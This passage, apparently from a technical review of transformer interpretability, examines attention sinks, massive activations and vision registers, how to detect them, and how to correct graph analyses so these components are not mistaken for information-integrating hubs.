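In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) link massive activations to an apparent collapse of a text's hidden states onto a few directions in middle layers. To measure this collapse, they stack the hidden states into a matrix with one row per token, compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, and calculate the entropy $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is $\sigma_j^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate.

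Let $M$ be the squared length of the start token's hidden state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all others, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. They prove that

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

so a long enough start token forces the entropy down.

The theorem does not show that the other tokens' representations become simpler, because a single row can produce the whole effect, much as a single token can produce high correlations between channels. Suppose a text has 512 tokens, the start token's hidden state has length 1,000, the others have length 1, and all 512 are perpendicular to one another. The first direction then accounts for 99.95% of the total, and the entropy is about 0.01 bits. Without the start token's row, the entropy is about 9 bits, the maximum for 511 tokens. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

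An ablation confirmed that massive activations cause the measured drop in entropy. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start token. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M, similar ablations removed the compression but not the sinks.

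Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information in the first fifth of their layers, compress it without further mixing until about 85% of the way through, and then refine it for the prediction. Simple classifiers trained on hidden states worked best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, which supports this proposal. But the start token's state is the same for every text, so it cannot have supplied the information those classifiers used, and any useful summary in the middle layers must be in other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves treat the massive activations as biases that don't depend on the input.

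### Reference frames

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) give a third, geometric account, arguing that sinks anchor a coordinate system for relating tokens to one another. They distinguish three types of coordinate system. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models have one dominant reference token, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, and the bidirectional text models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have one at each end of the text.

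They give the example of a path from "mouse" through the start token to "cat". In a causal model, no information can take that path, because nothing from "cat" reaches the start token. At most, both words can be compared with the same fixed vector, which would make the sink a shared constant. In BERT the path is possible, because the tokens at the start and end of the text can receive information from all of it.

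Much of their evidence comes from attention graphs, where a sink produces the expected pattern almost by definition. If every token gives more than 0.1 of its attention to the first token and less to all others, removing edges below 0.1 leaves a perfect star. At that threshold, the middle layers scored 0.96 for likeness to a star in LLaMA-3.2-3B, 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 in the bidirectional model, so the measure hardly separates the three types in those layers.

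Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, leaving the first token unrotated. Ruscio and colleagues also attribute the first token's special status to this lack of rotation, but it gives the token no advantage. The score between two rotated vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, so rotating every token by the same extra angle would change no score.

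In Pythia models, Ruscio and colleagues found that attention matrices depart from randomness within the first eight training steps, which they interpret as reference frames forming immediately. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed the training of Pythia 410M and found that massive activations and sinks appeared only around step 1,000, so the early structure need not be a sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* groups the reference-frame account with other work that uses sinks as stable reference points, including methods that exploit the nearly static keys of sink tokens. Such keys suit a reference point better than a hub that integrates information, which would have to vary with the input.

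### Catch, tag and release

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) come closest to giving sinks a task role. They propose that a sink later in the text "catches" the attention of a group of tokens, "tags" them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers can pick out the group by its tag. They think the older accounts are right about the first token.

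They prove that a two-layer attention model can use this mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. Each token has one channel for its number and one for its tag. Take the sequence 7, 2, separator, 4, 8:

1. In the first layer, 4 and 8 give nearly all their attention to the separator.
2. The separator's value vector contains a large tag and no number, so 4 and 8 keep their numbers and gain the same tag.
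3. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged tokens and ignores the rest, which gives the average, 6.

The separator is the hub of the first attention graph, and the answer depends on its position. But the separator doesn't combine the numbers, and it receives no attention in the second layer. The last token integrates them. The theorem shows only that this mechanism is sufficient, although the paper describes it as necessary.

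Evidence from a real model, Phi-3 Medium, is suggestive. In one head of layer 3, two sinks each caught a group of tokens, and the head's outputs formed matching clusters. Similar clusters appeared in layer 17. Zhang, Khan and Papyan then compressed the model by half with three methods, one of which preserves the weight structure they think causes sinks. All three versions did about equally well on MMLU questions without worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the version that kept its sinks came to outperform the other two, one of which did not improve at all. The methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so this is weak evidence that tagging caused the gap.

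The final version of *Attention Sinks* strengthens the case for integration by reporting that classifiers can read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. A full stop that gathered the words of a statement, computed whether it was true and passed the result on would be an integrative hub. A classifier alone can't show that this happens, because it may read information that the model never uses. Tokens might also differ in their tags because their queries select different sinks, in which case the sinks needn't have combined anything. Changing a sink's state and checking whether the model's answer changes would distinguish these possibilities.

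### Vision tokens that hold information about the whole image

The main evidence that some of these components carry information comes from image models. Darcet and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in an image from a single token, and it was much more accurate with an outlier token than with an ordinary one. Outliers tend to fall on plain background, so they must have received that information from elsewhere in the image. This supports the idea that large models use such patches as storage.

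*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated the test on more models. The summary token in the table is a token that plain vision transformers add to represent the whole image. PVT and Swin don't have one, so the paper averages their patches instead.

| Model | Summary token | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
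| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The original finding holds in the first three models. The smallest DINOv2 serves as a control because it has no real outliers, and there the difference nearly disappears. The pattern doesn't hold in Swin and PVT, which are hierarchical models that process an image at several resolutions. In PVT, outliers were worse at identifying the object but predicted their own position with 100% accuracy. The outliers may always fall on the same patch, which would also produce perfect accuracy.

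These results can be true even though Sun, Chen and colleagues found that replacing DINOv2's registers with their averages over many images hardly changes accuracy. The registers may hold information that the model doesn't need from them because other tokens hold it too.

Tests with trained registers point to such an overlap. A classifier that used the summary token and the average patch of the medium-sized DINOv2 model scored 85.07%, and 84.92% when the registers were added. Replacing the summary token with the registers gave 83.44%. The comparison includes no classifier trained on the average patch alone, so it doesn't show how much the registers contribute.

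A register would count as an integrative hub if the summary token took its content from it. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises this possibility and warns that the summary token could then lose its connection to particular places in the image. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP needs its outliers, but their experiments don't show whether the outliers supply a constant or a summary.

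Designers can also build registers specifically to integrate information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to every image in a sequence and uses them to collect global information and exchange it between images. These are the clearest case of registers that receive information from several sources and pass it on. Other models usually discard their registers at the end, but these proved useful for further tasks.

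### When graph tokens become sinks

Some language models take a graph, such as a network of papers and citations, as input in the form of special graph tokens. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) studies the graph tokens that acquire massive activations. These tokens can follow other tokens in the sequence, so the first-token argument does not rule out integration, and only an experiment can show whether it occurs.

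LLaGA, one of the two main models in the study, uses 111 graph tokens to describe a paper and a sample of its neighbours, with padding where neighbours are missing. Its two strongest sinks were always padding, and the token for the paper itself was never a sink. TEA-GLM compresses the neighbourhood into five tokens. The first two were usually the sinks, but later ones often received more attention. Ranking tokens by activation would therefore give different hubs than ranking them by attention.

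The table shows how accurately the models identified a paper's topic. In the last column, the sinks were swapped with two other random graph tokens.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Two strongest sinks removed | Two random other graph tokens removed | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 94.1% |
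| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% | 56.4% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

Removing the sinks barely affected performance, while removing other graph tokens often reduced it substantially. TEA-GLM's results on Cora are weak evidence because the model could barely do the task. Moving LLaGA's two strongest sinks to the front of the graph tokens changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

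The contrast was weaker when the models had to predict whether two papers were linked. On Cora, removing the sinks lowered TEA-GLM's accuracy from 63.7% to 60.3%, and removing other graph tokens lowered it to 59.2%. On PubMed, removing the sinks did slightly more harm than removing other graph tokens. Moving all of LLaGA's sinks to the front also lowered its score on this task by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

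Attention to LLaGA's padding sinks fell as the share of real graph tokens rose, as one would expect if the sinks absorb spare attention. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed all the sinks, new ones appeared across LLaGA's remaining graph tokens. LLaGA may therefore need some token to act as a sink, though not any particular one. New sinks rarely appeared in TEA-GLM.

### Which components can be ruled out

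The architecture alone rules out information integration for only one component, the first token of a causal model. For the others, the answer depends on experiments with particular models and tasks.

| Component | Where | Integrative hub? |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Any causal model | No |
| Massive activations, as values | Causal models where replacing them with their means changes nothing | No, for the tasks tested |
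| Sinks among graph tokens | LLaGA and TEA-GLM | Not for identifying topics, less clear for predicting links |
| Full stops and other later sinks | Causal models | Open |
| Sinks at special tokens | BERT and similar bidirectional models | Open |
| Outlier patches and registers | Plain vision transformers | Possible, since outlier patches hold global information |
| Outlier tokens | Hierarchical vision transformers | Open, and likely to depend on the design |
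| Registers that exchange information between images | *VGGT-Ω* | Likely, by design |

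## How can these components be detected?

Attention weights reveal sinks, individual hidden-state values reveal massive activations, and the lengths of token vectors reveal registers. No single measurement finds all three, and each of the usual thresholds fails on some models or texts. A node that stays the same when the text changes is more likely to be spurious, although a real hub can be stable too. The worked examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

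### Sink score and sink ratio

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the standard measure of sinks. In head $h$ of layer $l$, the sink score of token $k$ is the average attention it gets from itself and all later tokens in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h}=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{ik}^{l,h}$$

A head has a sink at token $k$ if this score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.3. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the sink ratio is the share of heads that pass:

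$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\alpha_k^{l,h}>\epsilon\right]$$

Gu and colleagues average the ratio over 100 texts. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a strict threshold, so they use 0.3 as a compromise and compare models only on texts of equal length, usually 64 tokens.

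Very short texts produce false positives. Under uniform attention, the first token's score is 0.07 in a 64-token text but 0.31 in a nine-token text, so even an untrained model would appear to have a sink. Scores for tokens near the end are also unreliable because they are averaged over only a few rows. In a head where every token attends only to itself, the last three tokens would score 0.33, 0.5 and 1, and all would count as sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues avoid this by looking for sinks only in the first half of a 64-token text, where each score is averaged over at least 33 rows.

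Sliding windows have the opposite effect. Half of the attention layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In a text of 512 tokens, only 128 tokens can attend to the first one in such a layer, so its score can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by the number of tokens that can attend to position $k$ corrects this.

A single ratio for the whole model can also be misleading. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio over all layers fell from 90.32% to 79.49%, which looks like a general weakening. But the ratio from the third layer on fell only from 91.53% to 90.85%.

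For vision transformers, *ASAP* (2026) detects sinks by comparing the largest column sum of the attention matrix with a threshold of 7 or 8. By this measure, sinks emerge at layer 8 of DeiT-Base and layer 12 of CLIP ViT-Large. The threshold suits models without a causal mask, where uniform attention gives every column a sum of 1. With a causal mask, uniform attention would bring the first token's column sum to 7 in a text of 616 tokens and to 8 in one of 1,674.

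### Size and ratio to the median

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a hidden-state value as a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value across all tokens and channels in that layer. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median in every layer.

The ratio is not enough by itself, since a value of 6 would pass in a layer with a median of 0.005. Nor is the absolute size, since a value of 150 is unremarkable in a layer where typical values are around 5. Even with both conditions, some cases are borderline, as the measurements of Sun, Chen and colleagues show:

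| Model | Five largest values | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477, 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264, 781, 51, 50.5, 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5, 468, 303 | 0.3 |

LLaMA2-13B has a clear gap after the second-largest value. In LLaMA2-7B, the fifth-largest value exceeds 100 but is only about 780 times the median. Mixtral's values decline gradually, and its tenth largest is still 183.

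Channels that are moderately large at many tokens need a different rule. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an older rule that selects channels whose magnitude is above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 25 such channels in LLaMA2-13B, which did not include either of the two with massive activations. Neither rule measures the jump in standard deviations that matters in a Pearson graph.

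A study can miss massive activations completely if it examines the wrong layers. In Qwen3 14B, they arise at block 14 of 80 and disappear at block 79, so neither the outputs of the first six layers nor the final output would contain them. Omitting the start token can also hide or shrink them. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B when they left it out, and only smaller ones in Gemma-3 models.

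Some signs appear before the massive activations and sinks themselves. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one channel in the input to the amplifying feed-forward block controls whether a token will develop massive activations. The channel is the same for every text, but models differ in which channel it is and whether its value must be high or low. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the spectrum of the hidden states changes over the two or three layers before a sink forms. Changing the spectrum directly could alter later sinks, but how well the spectrum predicted sinks varied between sets of prompts.

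### Thresholds after normalisation

Another detector uses the normalised values that attention blocks take as input. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues flag a graph token if it has a magnitude of at least 15 in one of a few chosen channels.

Searching only the channels known to carry massive activations in LLaMA2-7B can miss those in related models. The two graph models build on Llama-family models, but their most consistent spikes were in channel 1512, which is not one of LLaMA2-7B's known massive channels.

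A fixed threshold also isn't comparable across models with different numbers of channels. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, a normalised value can't exceed the square root of the number of channels. That limit is 64 with 4,096 channels and just under 30 with 896, so no token in the narrower model could pass a threshold of 30.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found that a threshold-based criterion from vision-language models transferred badly between two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. A threshold of 30 flagged 0.03% to 0.13% of tokens in the 3B model and 5.98% to 8.27% in the 7B model. The limit on normalised values may contribute to this difference, since smaller models usually have fewer channels, but this is a suspicion, not a published finding.

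### Token lengths

The usual way to detect registers in vision transformers is to measure the length of each patch's output vector before the final normalisation and plot the distribution of these lengths over many images. If the distribution has two separate humps, a cut-off between them identifies the outliers, but if it has only one, there is no natural cut-off. Darcet and colleagues used a cut-off of 150 and warned that it may not suit other models.

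Long vectors and high attention don't always coincide. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* shows a token that dominates the attention map of DINOv2-L without having an unusually long vector. Darcet and colleagues had found outlier tokens with long vectors in a DINOv2 model of this size, so the result may depend on which trained version is tested.

Plotting patch lengths also does not reveal the registers added to some models. The plot looks normal, but the registers are still in the attention graph, where they may be hubs, so the analyst has to list them by hand.

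### Why one detector cannot replace another

The sandwich-normalised models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues have many sinks but almost no massive activations. An analyst who checked only for large activations would wrongly conclude that these models' attention graphs have no sinks.

The opposite error is also possible. Gu and colleagues measured the sink ratio at the first token on three kinds of input:

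| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0% |

In the Mistral and LLaMA models, a repeated token has the same hidden state at every position, because these models add no position vector to the embedding. Every copy therefore develops massive activations, but the sink ratio is zero because the copies share the attention that would otherwise go to the first token. GPT-2 models do add position vectors, which probably explains why the first token remains distinct in GPT2-XL.

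### Does the node change when the text does?

Three changes to the text help to separate the effects of position, token and content:

1. Replace the first token and leave the rest of the text alone.
2. Put another passage in front of the text, so that its old first token is now in the middle.
3. Keep the length the same and change the topic.

After each change, one compares the node's hidden state with the original using cosine similarity and recomputes its sink score or degree. If the first position keeps its role after each of the three changes, the role depends on position rather than on the words.

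Existing experiments cover most of this procedure. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the first change in their vocabulary test, and almost every replacement still developed massive activations. Gu and colleagues found that the sink ratio barely differed across 17 kinds of text. Shi and colleagues fed Qwen3-4B inputs from different tasks and found that the length and direction of the first token's vector hardly changed once massive activations had formed. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so a shared embedding can't explain this.

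Whether a delimiter such as a full stop has massive activations can depend on what precedes it, which complicates tests that move tokens. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found massive activations at the start token but not at the first delimiter when the start token was in its usual place. When the start token came after the delimiter, both had them.

A node that has a fixed position and a high degree for every input is suspect, but it may still integrate information. A vision transformer's summary token, for example, occupies the same position for every image and could have a high degree each time, while the information it gathers changes completely. A constant state is stronger evidence that a node is spurious than a stable degree, because an integrative hub must pass on information that varies with the input.

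Cosine similarity can make a state look more constant across texts than it is. Suppose the state of a full stop has a value of 2,000 in one channel and values of magnitude 0.2 in the other 4,095. Even if those 4,095 values were unrelated in two texts, the similarity between the two states would be 0.99996. Repeating the comparison without the massive channels would reveal the difference.

If a node's degree varies between prompts, that doesn't rule out that it is a spurious hub either. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention to the start token in the middle layers of Pythia 410M differed between prompts, although that token's own state is the same for every prompt.

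### Sinks beyond the first token

Excluding the first token is enough only for some models, such as LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at that token. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, among others, they can also occur at several delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink ratio was 14.08% at the second token and 1.98% at the first.

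The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues identified can occur at any position. In DeepSeek-14B, they appeared at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned their hidden states towards that of the start token. Secondary sinks lasted 2 to 22 layers and received less attention than the start token. The start token's sink score was lowest around the layers where the secondary sinks emerged.

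Wong and colleagues detect these components by comparing each token's hidden state with the first token's in the same layer and flagging tokens whose similarity exceeds 0.95. This is informative only in layers where the first token already has its distinctive direction. The texts must also be long, since a standard 64-token test can't detect a sink at position 1,120. Later versions of a model need to be checked separately from the base model, because secondary sinks were weak or absent in small base versions of Qwen2 and became more prominent after further training on mathematics.

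Direction-based detection fails in some models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested a related cosine detector on image tokens, counting a token as a sink if it received more than 100 times the uniform share of attention. In models with full attention, the detector found every sink at all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. In Gemma-4, most of the tokens it flagged were not sinks by that definition, whatever the threshold.

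### Sinks that are not tokens

Detectors that look only at tokens also miss the learned number in gpt-oss's softmax denominator. If $z_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ and $s$ is the head's learned number, the attention weights are

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{z_{ik}}}$$

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this design to off-by-one attention, which adds a fixed constant to the denominator. In gpt-oss, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the learned term's share before it combines the value vectors and doesn't rescale the other weights. The visible weights in each row therefore sum to less than one:

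$$\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}=1-\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{z_{ik}}}$$

The share of attention taken by the learned term is one minus the row sum of the visible weights. If the visible weights add up to 0.2, the learned term has taken 80% of the attention. When this happens in every row, no token can have a sink score above 0.2, and the sink ratio is zero. The learned term is constant, but its share varies from token to token because it depends on the other scores.

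The larger gpt-oss model has 2,304 of these numbers, one for each of the 64 heads in its 36 layers. None of them is a node in the token graph, but they still change it, because the first token's row no longer contains a 1 and a random walk loses probability at every step. Rescaling the rows to sum to one would restore an ordinary random walk but erase the only visible trace of the sink. The first token also needs a separate check, because a model can have both kinds of sink, as DeepSeek-V4 does.

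### Detectors and their limits

The table lists the graphs that each component is most likely to distort.

| Component | Detector | Usual threshold | Graph affected | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink, causal model | Sink score for each head, then sink ratio | 0.3, on texts of 64 tokens | Token graphs, possibly head graphs | Very short texts, tokens near the end, sliding windows |
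| Attention sink, vision transformer | Largest column sum | 7 to 8 | Token graphs | Flags the first token of long texts if used on a causal model |
| Massive activation | Size and ratio to the median | 100 and about 1,000 | Channel graphs, zero-ablation graphs | Earliest and last layers, missing start token |
| Channel that is large at many tokens | Size across layers, tokens and texts | 6, at over 25% of layers and 6% of tokens | Cosine graphs of tokens | Misses channels that spike at one or two tokens |
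| Register or outlier patch | Length of token vectors | Gap between two humps, 150 in the largest DINOv2 | Token graphs of images | No gap, or high attention without a long vector |
| Secondary sink | Cosine similarity to the first token | 0.95 | Token graphs of long texts | Short texts, layers before the first token's direction forms |
| Learned softmax sink | One minus the row sum | None established | Token graphs, possibly head graphs | Rescaled rows hide it |

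## How should they be discounted before a hub is claimed?

No single correction works for every graph. Analysts can leave out sink tokens before they correlate channels, standardise channels before they compare tokens, and weight attention by the length of value vectors. Each step can also hide real structure or create false structure. Analysts should still compare any remaining hub with a null model that keeps the causal mask and the order of the layers, because these alone can produce hubs and even a rich club. The worked examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

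### Correct the graph, not the input

The simplest correction is to delete the suspect nodes from the graph, but only after running the model on the full text. Deleting a token from the input can damage the model's predictions or cause another token to become the sink, as happened in LLaGA.

Deleting nodes from a finished graph has side effects too. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 channels connect to every other channel, which gives the graph 39,180 edges, or 7.8% of all possible ones. Deleting those 40 channels removes every edge. If the analyst always keeps the strongest 7.8% of pairs, about 36,000 weaker edges replace them, and most of those could be noise. Huang and colleagues use this kind of rule with a density of 25%. A fixed threshold avoids adding weaker edges but can break the graph into pieces, so that average path length covers only the pairs that still have a path. It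 is safest to report results for both fixed density and a fixed threshold.

Removing any well-connected nodes will weaken a rich club. As a control, the analyst can delete the same number of unflagged nodes with similar degrees. If the club weakens just as much, the effect is not specific to the flagged nodes.

### Drop tokens from channel graphs and standardise token graphs

Standardising channels has no effect on a channel graph, because Pearson correlation already subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The table shows how standardising and other corrections affect the correlation between two otherwise unrelated channels over 512 tokens. The jumps are 200 standard deviations high. In the last column, half the tokens come from an image, and each channel's mean differs by two standard deviations between image and text.

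| Correction | Jump at token 1 | Jumps at token 1 and a full stop | Image–text difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Standardise channels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Drop token 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Drop all flagged tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlate ranks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Dropping the first position is enough only if no later token has massive activations. The analyst must also compute the means and standard deviations after dropping the tokens. Deleting the extreme channels instead of the tokens is less effective, because the remaining channels may have smaller jumps at the same token.

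Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, so one shared extreme adds only about $3/T$ to the correlation in a text of $T$ tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel note that earlier work recommended rank correlation because it is robust to outliers. But it can hide real coordination at rare tokens. If two channels both jump by 20 standard deviations at the five names in a text, their Pearson correlation is about 0.80 and their rank correlation is about 0.03. Neither ranking nor dropping tokens removes the difference between image and text, so each needs a separate graph.

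In cosine graphs of tokens, by contrast, standardising does help, and anyone deleting channels must decide how many to delete. In layer 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting the most dominant channel barely changed which tokens were similar. The remaining channels still explained 96.7% of the variation in the original similarities. After they deleted the top three, the figure was only 35.2%, so deleting just one would have made the outliers seem unimportant.

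Standardising avoids that choice, but it gives every channel equal weight, including those that hardly vary and may contain little information. It also leaves the outlier channels in the comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these channels correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so two tokens may still look similar partly because of their positions.

### Weighting attention by the value vector

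Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the standard correction for attention graphs. A value vector passes through an output matrix before it reaches the residual stream. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector after that step, they replace the attention weight $A_{ij}$ by the length of what the head actually adds:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

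They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens, full stops and commas received a lot of attention but generally contributed little. For separators, attention and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

Weighting attention by vector length moves common words down the ranking as well as sinks. In BERT, common words had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector length), although they received about as much attention. Their lower ranking may be right, since they do contribute less, but it means that a change in the ranking is not necessarily due to sinks.

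### A five-token example

Suppose a causal model reads five tokens. Each token after the first gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining tokens it can attend to, including itself. The value vector of token 1 has length 0.05, and the other value vectors have length 1.

| Token | Received attention | Weighted by value length | Token 1 removed, rows rescaled | Uniform attention among tokens 2 to 5 |
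|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 0.21 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Token 1 is a huge hub when measured by received attention. Weighting by value length moves it to third place, just behind token 3, and puts token 2 first. If the analyst removes token 1 and rescales each row to sum to one, token 2 still leads, with more than eight times the score of token 5. But these scores are exactly what the causal mask produces when attention is uniform. Token 2 leads only because more tokens can see it, so none of the remaining tokens is a hub.

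The weighting also works less well than the example suggests, because token 1 loses its lead only if its value vector is less than about a tenth as long as the others. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured this ratio in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models and found medians between 0.05 and 0.30. At 0.30, token 1 would score 1.26, still three times as high as the next token.

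Longer texts increase the sink's lead. With the same attention pattern over 512 tokens, token 1 receives about 410 and token 2 about 1.4. Even with a value length of 0.05, token 1 scores about 20 and remains by far the largest hub. Mudarisov and colleagues found something similar in real models. They classified heads by the position that most often contributed the most, and in some models the largest group was heads where that position was the sink. Value weighting therefore corrects the size of the sink's contribution, but it doesn't reliably remove the sink from the top of the ranking.

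### Short vectors can still have an effect

A vector's effect on a sum also depends on its direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how much of a head's output $o_i$ each token supplies:

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\!\big(o_i,f(x_j)\big)$$

A negative weight means a token works against the output. The paper compared this measure with attention and two length-weighted versions by deleting the value vectors that each rated most or least important. The new measure best predicted the effect on perplexity in four models, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. But the deletions left out sink tokens, so the main test supports the measure only for ordinary tokens.

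In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. They attribute this to the vector pointing slightly away from those of later tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and so cancelling some of the small contributions that add up when a head attends weakly to many tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative cosines in all five of their models. Fu and colleagues had found that zeroing this vector barely reduces performance, so the effect may be small. In any case, a constant vector that cancels noise would be regulating the head's output rather than integrating information.

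PageRank and most clustering measures need positive weights, so they can't use signed weights directly. Taking absolute values makes a token that opposes the output look the same as one that supports it. The sign is also unrelated to whether a token varies between texts.

Some sinks should not be discounted. Binkowski and colleagues point out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Such a token may still supply a constant, but only further tests can show this, so the analyst should flag the token rather than delete it.

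### Rescaling can turn silent heads into loud ones

After removing a sink, analysts often rescale each row so that it sums to one again. Suppose one head gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink and 0.03 to a name, while another gives 0.2 to the sink and 0.4 to a verb. Rescaling multiplies the name's weight by 20, to 0.60, and the verb's by 1.25, to 0.50. The first head now has the stronger edge, even though it contributes almost nothing to the model.

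This problem does not appear in the five-token example because every row after the first has the same share on the sink. In a real model, the shares differ between heads and tokens, so rescaling changes the ranking of the remaining tokens. It is safer to leave the rows unscaled and report how much attention the correction removed. Contribution weights have the same problem if the analyst normalises them separately for each head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoid it in their tests by dividing by the whole layer's output.

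Rescaling is sometimes harmless. Ferrando and Voita drop edges below a threshold, rescale the rest, and report no significant difference when they skip the rescaling. Their edge weights already account for the value vectors, so a sink with a short value vector had little weight even before any edges were dropped.

Graphs of heads can use a similar correction, though no study appears to have tried it. If a head's output length is roughly $(1-A_{is})\lVert u_i\rVert$, where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the non-sink value vectors, the analyst can correlate each factor separately between heads. If two heads only turn on and off together, their values of $1-A_{is}$ will be correlated but their lengths of $u_i$ will not. However, $u_i$ is unreliable when nearly all attention is on the sink, because it then depends on a few tiny weights.

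### Null models that keep the mask and the sink

The simplest null model for a causal attention graph is uniform attention, which shows how much attention each position gets from the mask alone. In the five-token example, it explains token 2's lead but not token 1's, because token 1 receives 4.20, compared with 2.28 under uniform attention.

A stricter null keeps the sink's column as it is and shuffles the other weights within each row, without moving any weight to a later token. Each row then stays as concentrated as before, and only the choice of tokens is random. The expected received attention of token $j$, for $j\ge2$, is

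$$\mathbb{E}[r_j]=\sum_{i=j}^{T}\frac{1-A_{i1}}{i-1}$$

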